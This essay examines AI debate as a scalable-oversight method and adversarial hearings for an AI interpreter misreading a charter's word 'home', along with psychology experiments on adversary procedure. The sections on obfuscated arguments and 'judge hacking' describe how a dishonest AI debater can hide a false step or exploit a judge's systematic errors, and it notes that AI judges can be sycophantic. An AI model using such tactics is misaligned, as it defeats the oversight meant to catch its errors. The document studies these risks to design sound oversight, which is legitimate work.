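The two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge who may know much less than either of them picks the winner. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, Alice and Bob both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because each can expect the other to expose anything false.

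"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller then has to judge only the last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

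Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. A judge working alone can settle only the questions it has time to work out. With one adviser, the judge can also accept any answer that comes with a proof it can check quickly, just as it could check a completed sudoku. Problems whose answers can be checked this way form the class NP.

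A single adviser is less useful when the claim is that nothing better exists, for example that no other reading of a clause has more support, because a proof would have to cover every alternative. A second adviser who wants to win will present a better alternative if there is one. Longer exchanges can also settle claims such as "White can win this game whatever Black does". With enough turns and perfect play by both advisers, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes.

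Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 170. Bob asks for the count in each half of the range, and Alice says 95 below 500 and 75 above. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob challenges the upper one, which should be 73, and Alice has to split that range the same way. After about ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range a million times longer would need only about twenty more splits.

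Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, because the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. A dispute about the word "home" may also never come down to a question as clear as whether 997 is prime. The wording, the drafting history, the purpose and the earlier rulings are all relevant, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but they aren't sure this gives the right answer in general.

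Debate also differs from a court in that nobody is forced to lie, because each debater chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. That is a sensible rule for training honest systems, but if Alice and Bob both think "home" naturally means "registered address", nobody will argue for the houseboat family. A hearing about a charter therefore has to assign each advocate a reading, even though this rewards one of them for defending the worse reading.

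Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method. After training, a developer can use the system's first answer without holding a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this kind of training with an AI judge. An operator could train an AI interpreter the same way, but could also hold a debate in each disputed case, which is closer to what courts do.

### When nobody can find the false step

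In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem with debate that had turned up in experiments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones, so that the opponent knows one of them is wrong but can't tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a thousand-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which proves that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take impractically long. If only one range contains a factor, Bob has one chance in 1,000 of picking it, and Alice may not know which range it is either.

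In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks up the claim, but Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false step. Alice then has to choose a part and argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low. Here Bob could give each of the 1,000 ranges a probability of 99.9%. He would then expect one of them to be false, which is enough to make Alice's claim false. She can win only by showing that one of his probabilities is clearly wrong, which she can't do.

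The drawback is that Bob could give the same figures if the number really were prime, and an honest Alice would lose. She would need a different proof whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. They show that an honest prover can win if she can find one stable argument. They also show that an honest estimator, using about as much computation as the prover, can win on average against a false claim even when the argument for it is unstable. When the method fails, it therefore tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. Three members of the team found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

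Legal arguments vary a lot in stability. Suppose the authority's case is a chain of five claims, all of which must be true, while the family's rests on five separate supports, any three of which would be enough. If the claims are independent, the results are:

| Probability of each claim | The chain holds | At least three of five supports hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 80% | 33% | 94% |

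Lawyers distrust long chains of reasoning, and these rules give advocates good reason to avoid them. But sometimes the right reading depends on such a chain, as when one clause defines a word, a second limits the definition and a third applies it. Prover-estimator debate might reject that reading unless the judge could confirm each step with near certainty.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler choice. Bob may either show that Alice's argument would fail if a few of its parts were wrong, in which case she loses, or pick one part to dispute. The paper's example is a claim that most published papers support some assumption, but the example works equally well with rulings in place of papers.

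Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 earlier rulings treat registration only as evidence of where someone lives. If fewer than half do, she has misdescribed at least 17 of them, and Bob has about a 96% chance of finding at least one by checking ten of the 66 at random. If she had claimed only 50 of the 99, a single misdescribed ruling could reverse the majority, and ten checks would find it just 20% of the time. Bob can therefore object to the narrower claim without checking any rulings.

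Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this holds for every claim, not just on average. But each layer of argument increases the number of debates needed. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false part at each of three layers, a single debate reaches the false claim one time in 64, so the debaters have to repeat it many times. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that relies only on asking a human judge questions can do substantially better on the same problems.

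Obfuscation is probably a smaller danger in arguments about a charter than in arguments about a large computer program. An advocate might claim that nothing in ten thousand pages of drafting history treats an unregistered dwelling as a home, but an AI opponent can read them all to check. Disputes about the meaning of a passage that both sides have found are harder to resolve.

### How little the judge has to check

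Debate would be of little practical use if the judge had to read everything. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no items, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Their main technique is a form of cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step.

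For a calculation with a million steps, about 20 bits are enough to identify the step Bob disputes, and three more are enough to check it. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly fixed number of bits.

An advocate's citations could work the same way. The authority's advocate would file every quotation it relies on, the family's advocate would point to one that leaves out a crucial word, and the judge would look up that page. But the theorem assumes that the judge checks the disputed step correctly. A judge can do that when a word is missing, but may misjudge whether a passage supports a reading.

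### A judge with a blind spot

Having several judges hear the same debate tends to even out their random mistakes, but not mistakes that all lean one way. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer the argument towards questions on which the judge is reliably wrong. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this "judge hacking".

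A departure is this kind of mistake. If an interpreter equates homes with registered addresses, the authority's advocate can exploit the error without lying, by keeping the argument about the register. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* includes this problem in its theory. It treats the judge as a source of answers that may be both random and systematically wrong, so a safe design has to cope with both.

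Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. Suppose eleven jurors vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A jury therefore helps only if its members don't share the bias the advocate is exploiting.

### Courtrooms made of language models

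*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system that copies the courtroom more directly. Language models act as advocates, judge and jurors to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. The judge scores the advocates' arguments on criteria such as accuracy and relevance. The jurors then read an anonymised transcript and vote, and the judge's scores break any tie.

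D3 has two versions. In the one that uses less computation, three advocates for each answer write separate defences, and the judge scores each side's combined case once. In the other, one advocate for each answer revises its case for up to five rounds, stopping early if the scores settle. The jurors have assigned characters, such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, but one underlying model fills every role. Harrasse and colleagues also run comparisons twice with the answers in opposite order, and count how often the system wrongly picks answers from its own model family. A charter hearing could use both checks.

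*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes two other systems, both based on Chinese courts, that simulate whole trials. In AgentCourt, AI lawyers improve their arguments by practising against each other. SimCourt takes AI participants through the five stages of a trial, and its developers score it by how well it predicts the final judgment. Predictive accuracy is a reasonable way to score a forecast, but it would be a bad test for an interpreter that may be misreading its charter. In the houseboat case, for example, the best prediction after several hundred registered-address rulings is that the family will lose, whether or not those rulings read the charter correctly.

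Zhang and colleagues' own system plays the judge. Lawyers practise for appeals in moot courts, where their peers question them as the judges might. Zhang and colleagues had language models generate the questions that particular US Supreme Court justices might ask. They tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, on 62 cases from 2024. People often found the questions realistic, and they covered most of the important legal issues.

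But the models asked too few kinds of questions and were prone to sycophancy, or going along with whoever is speaking. In one test for sycophancy, an advocate suddenly began arguing for the other side, which a real justice would challenge. A sycophantic AI judge would be poorly suited to judging debates, because it would let weak arguments stand whenever the opponent missed them.

The advocate's role may be the easiest for current AI. *Automating oral argument* gives more detail on Unikowsky's test, in which Claude answered the justices' questions from *Williams v. Reed*. Unikowsky left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, tidied the transcript and added a synthetic voice. Claude made several clever arguments that had not occurred to Unikowsky, who had argued the case. The test was slightly easier than a real hearing because the justices had framed their questions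 for a human lawyer and could not press Claude on its own answers.

Unikowsky also asked Claude for three arguments that the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported the client's case. The amendment had nothing to do with the dispute, and Claude was reluctant until Unikowsky insisted. Its three arguments were fluent, which Unikowsky took as a sign of its ability. That ability is also a risk for a court that wants to know what a text means, because an advocate that can argue well from an irrelevant clause can make a bad reading sound respectable. Such a court therefore needs an equally capable advocate on the other side.

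Courts have not welcomed AI advocates. In March 2025 a litigant without a lawyer tried to present an argument to a New York appeals court through an AI avatar without asking first, and the judges were displeased. In late 2026 a federal judge in Illinois barred the use of AI during argument. Unikowsky would start with a pilot in which only people without lawyers could use AI, with instructions to cite only cases already in the briefs.

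### A hearing on the word "home"

A hearing on the removal clause could combine several of these ideas. It would begin with a neutral question, such as whether the boat was the family's home. Asking instead whether the authority had removed the family from a registered address would decide the result in advance.

The interpreter then publishes the reading it plans to apply, and the family and the authority propose theirs. Two or three models from different developers read the charter, the drafting history and the facts, but not the earlier rulings, and add any serious reading that is missing. Suppose the final list has three:

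- A home is a person's registered address.
- A home is the place where a person lives.
- A home is a building, fixed to land, in which a person lives.

The operator holds a debate between the interpreter's reading and each of the two others, drawing lots to decide which AI advocate defends which reading. The operator then repeats each debate with the advocates swapped, making four in all, so that a difference in skill shows up as a change in the result. (Suttle randomised the advocates in tests of AI judges for a similar reason.) If both rivals beat the interpreter's reading, the registered address, the operator holds two more debates to choose between them. The parties keep their own lawyers, who file arguments beforehand and may reply afterwards.

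Each advocate may cite the charter, its drafting history, dictionaries from the time, earlier rulings and the facts on record. Software confirms that every quotation is accurate and shows the judge the surrounding paragraph. An advocate who cites a ruling must also say whether that case depended on the disputed point. This rule is important here because none of the hundreds of earlier rulings depended on the choice between a home and a registered address.

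Both sides file their opening arguments at the same time. Carro and colleagues did this in their experiments because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Each advocate then attacks the claim the other side most depends on. The family's advocate might rely on the voting clause's different wording, and the authority's advocate might reply that the drafters used two phrases for one idea. The family's advocate can then ask for another place in the charter where they did this. The judge can check any example the authority's advocate offers. Finding none would weaken the authority's reply without proving the family's reading.

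The judge may choose a reading or find that the text does not settle the matter. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too hard to answer, provided the opponent gets a chance to show otherwise. An advocate could reasonably argue this if the case were about a tent. Whoever can amend the charter would then know that it needs amending.

### Who judges, and who built the advocates

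The simplest choice is for the interpreter to judge the debate itself, since it has to write the ruling anyway. But Irving and colleagues worried about judges who already believe the false statement one side opens with, and this interpreter has believed one for years. Debate theory is also of little help, because it explains how a weak judge can supervise stronger debaters, while the interpreter may be as capable as the advocates and could have built either case alone. The argument for letting it judge therefore rests mostly on Fuller and Randall's idea that hearing opposing sides keeps a judge from deciding too early.

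A separate model has no past rulings to defend, and the operator can keep the interpreter's rulings from it except where an advocate cites them. But it may still tend to read texts the same way as the interpreter. *SLMJury* (2026) tested AI judges on marking answers right or wrong, and its best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. The operator would also have to decide whether the separate judge's verdict binds the interpreter. At a minimum, the interpreter should have to explain any disagreement with the verdict, as it would with a neutral advocate's opinion.

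Human panels are closest to the original proposal. People's mistakes are less likely to match a model's, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate improved human judgments but mostly not those of weaker AI models. But people have their own biases, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether debaters can exploit them with rhetorical tricks. The panel should not consist of officials who use the address register every day.

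People are also slow and expensive, so an operator might send them only the cases where the interpreter and a separate AI judge disagree. The panel would then miss every misreading the two models share, so it should also hear some cases chosen at random.

The advocates should be equally good, whoever the judge is. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of one model, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Using copies also allows each debater to see the other's internal calculations from earlier turns. Irving and colleagues think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both copies make.

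Advocates from different developers are less likely to overlook the same argument, but one of them may be better at arguing. The operator can have both variety and equally skilled advocates by using different models at different stages of the hearing. Variety matters most in proposing the readings and searching for evidence, so models from several developers can do that work. Two copies of one model can then argue from the shared file.

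## Does opposition correct a judge's first impression?

Such a hearing is wasted effort if the interpreter rules as it would have without hearing the advocates. Fuller and Randall believed that opposition keeps a judge from settling too early on a familiar answer. Since 1972, psychologists, lawyers and economists have tested that belief on people, mostly students. Their experiments support part of it. They also show that taking a side affects the advocate, a drawback that Fuller and Randall did not dwell on.

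### Fifty statements about a bar fight

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind, of the University of North Carolina, published the first of these experiments in 1972. Damaska describes it in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Student judges had to decide whether a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it was not.

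Before the trial, the experimenters gave half of the judges a first impression by reading them a series of cases in which the act in question usually turned out to be unlawful, according to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the team's work. In the adversary version of the trial, one student then read the 25 statements for the prosecution and another read the 25 for the defence. In the inquisitorial version, a single student read the same 50 statements, still sorted into two groups.

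Having one reader or two made no reliable difference to judges without the planted impression. Judges with the impression found the defendant guilty more often when one person read everything than when two people shared the reading. The gap was widest at an interim count, when judges had heard only the damaging statements. Two readers therefore helped biased judges to hold back, roughly as Fuller and Randall predicted.

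This effect is surprising because neither "advocate" argued anything or answered the other. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges expect an advocate to be one-sided and so discount what they hear, but are less critical of a single presenter who seems balanced. If that is right, part of the benefit of advocates comes from the judge's distrust of them. A neutral summary of the houseboat case would then be riskier than two partisan ones with the same content, because the interpreter would be less critical of it.

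Damaska had several objections to the experiment:

- The judges sat and listened in both versions. In a real inquisitorial trial the judge asks the questions, so the experiment left out the main feature of the system it was supposed to test.
- Nobody knew the right answer. The biased judges who convicted may have been correct, and those who resisted their bias may have been wrong.
- With 25 statements on each side, the case was perfectly balanced, so a small push could decide it.
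- The judges took the facts as given and only had to apply a legal standard to them. That resembles closing arguments more than the hearing of evidence.

Freedman (1998), a firm defender of the adversary system, called the criticism of this study "devastating" and thought it destroyed the study's usefulness. That is fair if the dispute is about facts, but if it is about meaning, the last objection counts in the study's favour. Everybody agrees that the family lived on the boat for nine years, and the interpreter has to decide whether that makes it a "home". The student judges had a similar task. The planted bias also suits the comparison, because a series of earlier cases with the same outcome is a small version of the interpreter's own history.

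The comparison is limited because the students' bias was new and concerned the outcome, whereas the interpreter has applied its reading in several hundred rulings. The experimenters also gave the students their legal standard, so none of them had picked up a wrong one that an advocate could expose. The study is therefore evidence that opposition can weaken an expectation about who should win, but it did not test whether opposition can change a judge's reading.

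Diamond and Zeisel report that the team later repeated its experiments in France, Germany and England. Students in all three countries and the United States preferred the adversary procedure when they could choose. Diamond and Zeisel found this impressive in countries whose courts work differently. But the preference is evidence of what people consider fair, and people can prefer a procedure that makes more mistakes. The two reviewers also thought the laboratory versions of the procedures differed from each other far more than real American and European trials do.

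### Partisans search harder when they are losing

The second experiment was about the lawyers. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to investigate a similar case. Two old friends who gambled together met in a tavern. One knocked the other down and threw something at him, and the man on the floor stabbed his attacker with a piece of glass.

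Each student worked in a separate cubicle and had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter. Facts cost points, which the students believed would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last, as harder-to-find facts do in a real investigation. Half of the students were partisans, who each represented one of the two men and stood to earn more if he won. The others were neutrals, who were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the result. Each student also learned whether the opponent was a partisan or a neutral.

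The experimenters arranged for a quarter, half or three quarters of the facts each student found to help that student's side. For the neutrals, they counted the facts that helped one chosen party. The table gives the average number of facts each group bought, combining both kinds of opponent.

| Share of facts that helped | Bought by neutrals | Bought by partisans |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 |
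| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically reliable. Partisans investigated harder than neutrals when the early facts went against their side, but not otherwise. Lind and colleagues attribute this to the groups' different goals, since neutrals can stop investigating once they feel confident about the case, while partisans can stop once they expect to win it.

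Freedman reads the result as support for Fuller and Randall, because the neutrals stopped before they had all the evidence, and says that partisans also tend to stop early, but less so. The table doesn't support the claim about partisans. Those with a strong case bought fewer facts than anyone else, although chance could explain that gap. An advocate for the harbour authority who already has hundreds of favourable rulings has little reason to read the drafting history.

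The family's advocate is in the opposite position, with nearly every earlier ruling against them. The experiment found the extra effort in that position. So an advocate, if there is one, is likely to search hardest when a misreading is well established.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like the students. Each student had only one case, whereas a lawyer with a hundred may neglect a hopeless one and work on those that can be won. This is a good objection to using the experiment as evidence about human lawyers, but it applies less to AI advocates, since an operator can give each case its own copy of the advocate and a fixed budget for searching. However, an AI advocate has no pay at stake, and whether it also searches harder when it is losing depends on how its developers trained it.

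### From 25–75 to 36–64

After buying facts, the students chose which ones to send to the judge. Neutrals passed on about the same mix of facts as they had found, while partisans left out nearly everything that hurt their side. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both.

The number of distinct facts was between 18 and just over 20 for every kind of pair, with no reliable differences. This experiment doesn't support the claim, often made by lawyers, that the adversary system brings out more of the facts.

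When a quarter of the facts favoured one man, two neutrals gave the judge a file split 25–75, while two partisans gave the judge one split about 36–64. When the facts were evenly balanced, both kinds of pair gave the judge an evenly balanced file.

The students' purchases explain most of the shift. When both students were partisans, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, and a quarter of them, about 7, were helpful. The one with the strong case bought 17, and three quarters of them, about 13, were helpful. If each student sends the judge only the helpful facts, the weaker side supplies 7 of the 20, or 35%. If both had bought the same number, the split would have stayed at 25–75.

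Whether this is a correction or a distortion depends on how well the first facts represent all the facts. Suppose the first search for the houseboat file covers only the harbour office, and 25% of the facts it finds favour the family. If the full evidence is evenly divided, the neutral file is wrong by 25 percentage points and the adversary file by 14. But if 25% of all the facts favour the family, the neutral file is exactly right and the adversary file overstates the family's case by 11 points. The adversary file is more accurate whenever more than about 30% of all the facts favour the family.

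The experiment probably understates how much opposition corrects a judge's first impression. It fixed the share of helpful facts at 25% for the student with the weak case, however many facts that student bought. In a real case where the early evidence is misleading, a lawyer who kept looking would find helpful facts at a higher rate.

The houseboat case favours partisans because it is set up so that an interpreter who checks only the register starts with a misleading impression. In an ordinary removal case, where the register and the facts agree, the same partisans would make a weak claim look stronger than it is.

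Pairs with one partisan and one neutral tilted the file towards the partisan's side every time. A 50–50 split reached the judge as 60–40, and a 75–25 split in the partisan's favour became 88–12. Lind and colleagues thought this arrangement might suit criminal trials if the public wants the defendant to have a standing advantage. In a charter dispute, it would be a mistake to give the family only a neutral official while the authority keeps its own lawyer.

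Arguments about a text do not add up as these facts did. One clause that uses "registered address" where the removal clause uses "home" can outweigh thirty rulings that repeat a phrase, so the percentages mean little for such arguments. The finding about effort does carry over. Somebody has to read the voting clause with the family's problem in mind, and the student who was losing was the most likely to keep reading.

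### When only one side knows

In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and their colleagues ran an experiment in which one party held a decisive secret, a feature missing from the two North Carolina experiments. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises the design. One player, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held information that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties developed all the facts while a referee waited to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. This was a fairer test of inquisitorial procedure than the 1972 experiment because the referee could ask questions.

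The inquisitorial referee uncovered more and decided more accurately when the other player, "Mr. Right", had no idea what Mr. Wrong was hiding, but the adversarial version did better on both counts when Mr. Right had a clue. This is probably because an opponent presses hard on a point he suspects, while a referee with no suspicions can still question everyone.

This fits Milgrom and Roberts's condition that each party must know which facts would help it. In a dispute about what "home" means, the material is public, so the situation in which the inquisitorial referee did better should be uncommon. A family without a lawyer may still be as ignorant as Mr. Right was, because it has access to the drafting history but doesn't know that one page of it matters.

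Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the trials in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's argument for adversarial procedure relies on the judge drawing the right conclusion when a well-informed party presents no evidence. The people in these trials did not draw that conclusion, and according to Guerra and colleagues, the inquisitorial referees made more accurate decisions. An operator could at least instruct an AI judge to consider what each side's silence implies, but it may not do this well.

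Adversarial deciders were also more inclined to split the stakes equally. That is a sensible hedge when the dispute is over money, but it is dangerous when the dispute is over what a text means. An interpreter that heard two strong cases and looked for a middle position might settle on a rule such as the one-year test for boats, which neither side proposed and the charter does not contain.

Some results favour competition. Guerra and colleagues mention an experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) in which two competing experts told the truth more often than critics of the adversary system would expect, and jurors made better decisions as a result.

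In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, the two sides of a lawsuit spend money to win. The side in the right gets a head start of θ, so the other side must outspend it by more than θ to win. A larger θ represents a judge who does more of the investigating. In theory, the two sides' combined spending averages the amount in dispute minus θ. With 100 in dispute, they would spend an average of 80 when θ is 20 and 40 when θ is 60. When θ was larger, the players did spend less, and they also settled fewer cases.

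The model assumes that the judge's own inquiry always favours the side that deserves to win. If the interpreter is committed to the registered address, the harbour authority gets the head start instead. The formula for spending stays the same, but the family now has to outspend the authority by more than θ to get the right result, and a more active judge makes the family's position worse.

### What taking a side does to the advocate

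Frankel complained that lawyers know the truth and hide it, but later experiments suggest that many lawyers stop seeing it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a class exercise at two leading American law schools. In each group of three students, one argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one sat as the judge. The case was a real insider trading dispute, and the legal question was what an insider must gain from passing on a tip before someone who trades on it commits a crime.

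Over six semesters, 391 students argued for either the government or the defendant and then predicted how the Supreme Court would rule. In most semesters they had 15 to 30 minutes to read and ten minutes to argue. Of those who had argued for the government, 50% predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Sides were assigned more or less at random, so the role itself caused the gap. In two semesters, half of the students read a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" before making their prediction. The reminder had no detectable effect, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

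This is some of the best evidence about disputes over meaning. No student had private information, and all had just heard the other side's case. A disagreement about law was enough to produce the bias. But Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is also compatible with 70% of the students being unbiased.

The students who sat as judges fell in between, at 40%. That is mildly reassuring, because the ruling depends on the judge's view, not the advocates'. It doesn't show that the judges were right, since the experiment had no correct answer to compare them with.

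The same thing happens to people whose job is to be neutral. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes a study in which 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists trained for two days in scoring how likely sex offenders are to reoffend. Weeks later they came back for what they believed was paid consulting work. They all scored the same four files, but half believed the prosecution had hired them and half believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Different experts usually score these tests within a few points of each other, but here the differences often exceeded the normal error.

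A court might hear from a historian or a linguist about what "home" meant when the charter was written. This study is a reason for the court, rather than the parties, to ask the question, without telling the expert which answer each side prefers.

Partisan lawyers can change what witnesses remember, too. In the two studies in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, students watched a film of a fight, spoke to a student lawyer and testified a week later. Those who had spoken to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. This problem affects disputes about fact, but not disputes about what a charter means, because the text doesn't change when a lawyer studies it.

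*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people in the legal system interpret evidence, what they believe and what they feel. The review agrees with critics who think combative lawyering does more harm than good. O'Sullivan (2008), in *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity*, reports earlier research by the legal psychologist Dan Simon suggesting that an adversarial structure may also bias investigators.

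These findings do not contradict the 1972 experiment, which measured the judge's bias, not the advocate's. But an advocate's conviction can do harm in a charter case. Someone has to point out when the text leaves a question open, as it may with a tent, and an advocate who has come to believe the text is clear won't do so. Biased advocates also misjudge when to settle and when to appeal.

### Arguing against oneself

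A remedy that takes fewer resources than a second advocate would be to have one person argue against their own view. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested a simple form of this on 468 students at twelve American law schools. The students represented one side in a personal injury case, predicted what a court would award, and said what a fair settlement would be. Half were told to list the weaknesses of their own case.

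The list made the students' predictions less biased, but not their judgments of what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky also measured each student's need for closure, the wish for a clear answer over an ambiguous one. Students with a strong need for closure were more biased on both questions. This tendency closely resembles Fuller and Randall's premature closure, though here it appeared in advocates rather than judges.

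Earlier studies of the technique had mixed results. It worked very well in one simulated negotiation but failed with practising lawyers in their own cases, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in the result. Other approaches have done worse. Offering students 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce their bias, and telling people about a bias and asking them to avoid it doesn't reduce it either.

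So self-criticism helps more with questions whose answers someone can later check, such as what the court will do, than with judgments of what is right. Deciding what "home" means is closer to a judgment of what is right. An interpreter asked for the weaknesses of its own reading may list sensible ones and still keep the reading.

A separate opponent avoids that problem, but one who is only playing a part may be easier to dismiss than a dissenter who believes the ruling is wrong. Spamann's experiment suggests that this difference can shrink quickly. The students had not chosen their sides, yet after about forty minutes many of those who had argued for the government thought it would win. Devil's advocates can come to believe their own case, which is useful when their job is to keep objecting, though it is a drawback if they must later give neutral advice.

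A copy of a model that has argued a case should never judge it. People assigned to argue a side stay biased toward it after the role ends, and it would be unwise to assume that a model is immune while its own arguments are still in its context. An operator can still get the benefit of advocacy by having one copy argue for the family and another judge.

### Judges who have read the file

European judges often start with a file, whereas the judges in the 1972 experiment started with a vague expectation. Damaska thought that reading the file inevitably produces the kind of early theory that worried Fuller and Randall, and that the theory then influences which questions the judge asks. Judges know about this danger, which reduces it somewhat. Freedman quotes Boštjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Yugoslavia and found that somebody who opens a file containing only the police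 report "cannot but be partial". This is one clerk's experience of criminal cases, in which the police write the first account of the case.

Laboratory research supports the mechanism Damaska had in mind. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, surveys experiments in which people fit the evidence into a story. They reason from the evidence to a provisional interpretation, then from that interpretation back to the evidence, and repeat this until everything seems consistent. They can end up favoring one side while believing they are impartial. These findings give some support to Fuller and Randall's account of how a working guess becomes a ruling.

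Requiring the judge to write out reasons might interrupt the process. Lawyers say a bad decision sometimes "won't write", meaning its flaws show up when the judge tries to justify it on paper. Zenker et al. (2018) report that studies comparing written with oral reasons are inconclusive. The houseboat ruling was very easy to write because each step followed from the one before.

Judges from adversarial countries are not obviously better at reading a case file on their own. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from seven countries spent up to 55 minutes on an appeal in an international criminal case while a computer recorded which documents they used. Their habits differed from country to country, but not between common-law and civil-law systems. So if opposition helps, the benefit comes from the hearing itself rather than from habits of mind that judges develop there.

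The same experiment randomly assigned the judges different precedents, which had barely any effect. Precedent would probably affect an AI interpreter more, since GPT-4o followed it closely in Posner and Saran's tests. An interpreter that builds each ruling on the last one also has a stronger first impression than any of these experiments gave people, so results from people who had held a view for ten minutes may overstate how easily advocates would change its view. But a fresh copy of the interpreter that has not read the earlier rulings would have no such impression to overcome.

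Damaska proposed a better experiment than the 1972 one. Witnesses would watch a film of a crime, so the experimenter would know exactly what had happened. Some judges would question the witnesses, and others would listen to two lawyers question them. The experimenter would bias half the judges in each group beforehand, then check every judge's findings against the film.

An AI interpreter makes it easy to run a version of this experiment on questions of meaning. Instead of watching the film, copies of the interpreter would read a short charter with a disputed clause whose meaning experts agree on. To create the bias, some copies would first read a few hundred rulings that misread the clause, and the others would not. Within each group, some copies would hear opposed advocates, some would read the same points in a neutral summary, and some would investigate alone. If the advocates corrected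 the bias only as well as the summary did, the benefit would come from the arguments, and the operator could do without the contest.

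## Readings that no litigant has reason to argue

In the experiments on opposed advocates, researchers supplied an advocate for each answer. Real litigants choose their own arguments and pay only for those that might help them win. A correct reading can therefore go unargued for years, even when both sides have able lawyers.

Suppose a housing agency evicts a tenant from a flat where she lives and has her registered address. The agency held a hearing but gave her only two days to prepare, which she calls unfair. The interpreter's draft ruling repeats that a home means a registered address, then turns to the two days. The charter protects the tenant whichever way the interpreter reads "home", so her lawyer won't spend time on the word. The agency has a mild reason to keep the phrase, because a broader reading would oblige it to hold more hearings. The two readings disagree only about people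 who are not in the case:

| | Registered there | Not registered there |
|---|---|---|
| Lives there | Both readings protect the tenant | Only "where a person lives" protects a houseboat family or an unregistered lodger |
| Does not live there | Only "registered address" protects someone who moved out but stayed on the register | Neither reading protects a visitor |

Somebody will probably challenge the phrase eventually, but perhaps very late. Suppose every removal leads to a ruling, one removal in 500 involves an unregistered home, and one in ten of the families in those homes has an advocate who objects to the phrase. The objection would then reach the interpreter about once in 5,000 rulings.

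### Why American courts wait for the parties

American courts accept this risk on purpose. Under the party presentation principle, a court decides only the questions the parties raise.

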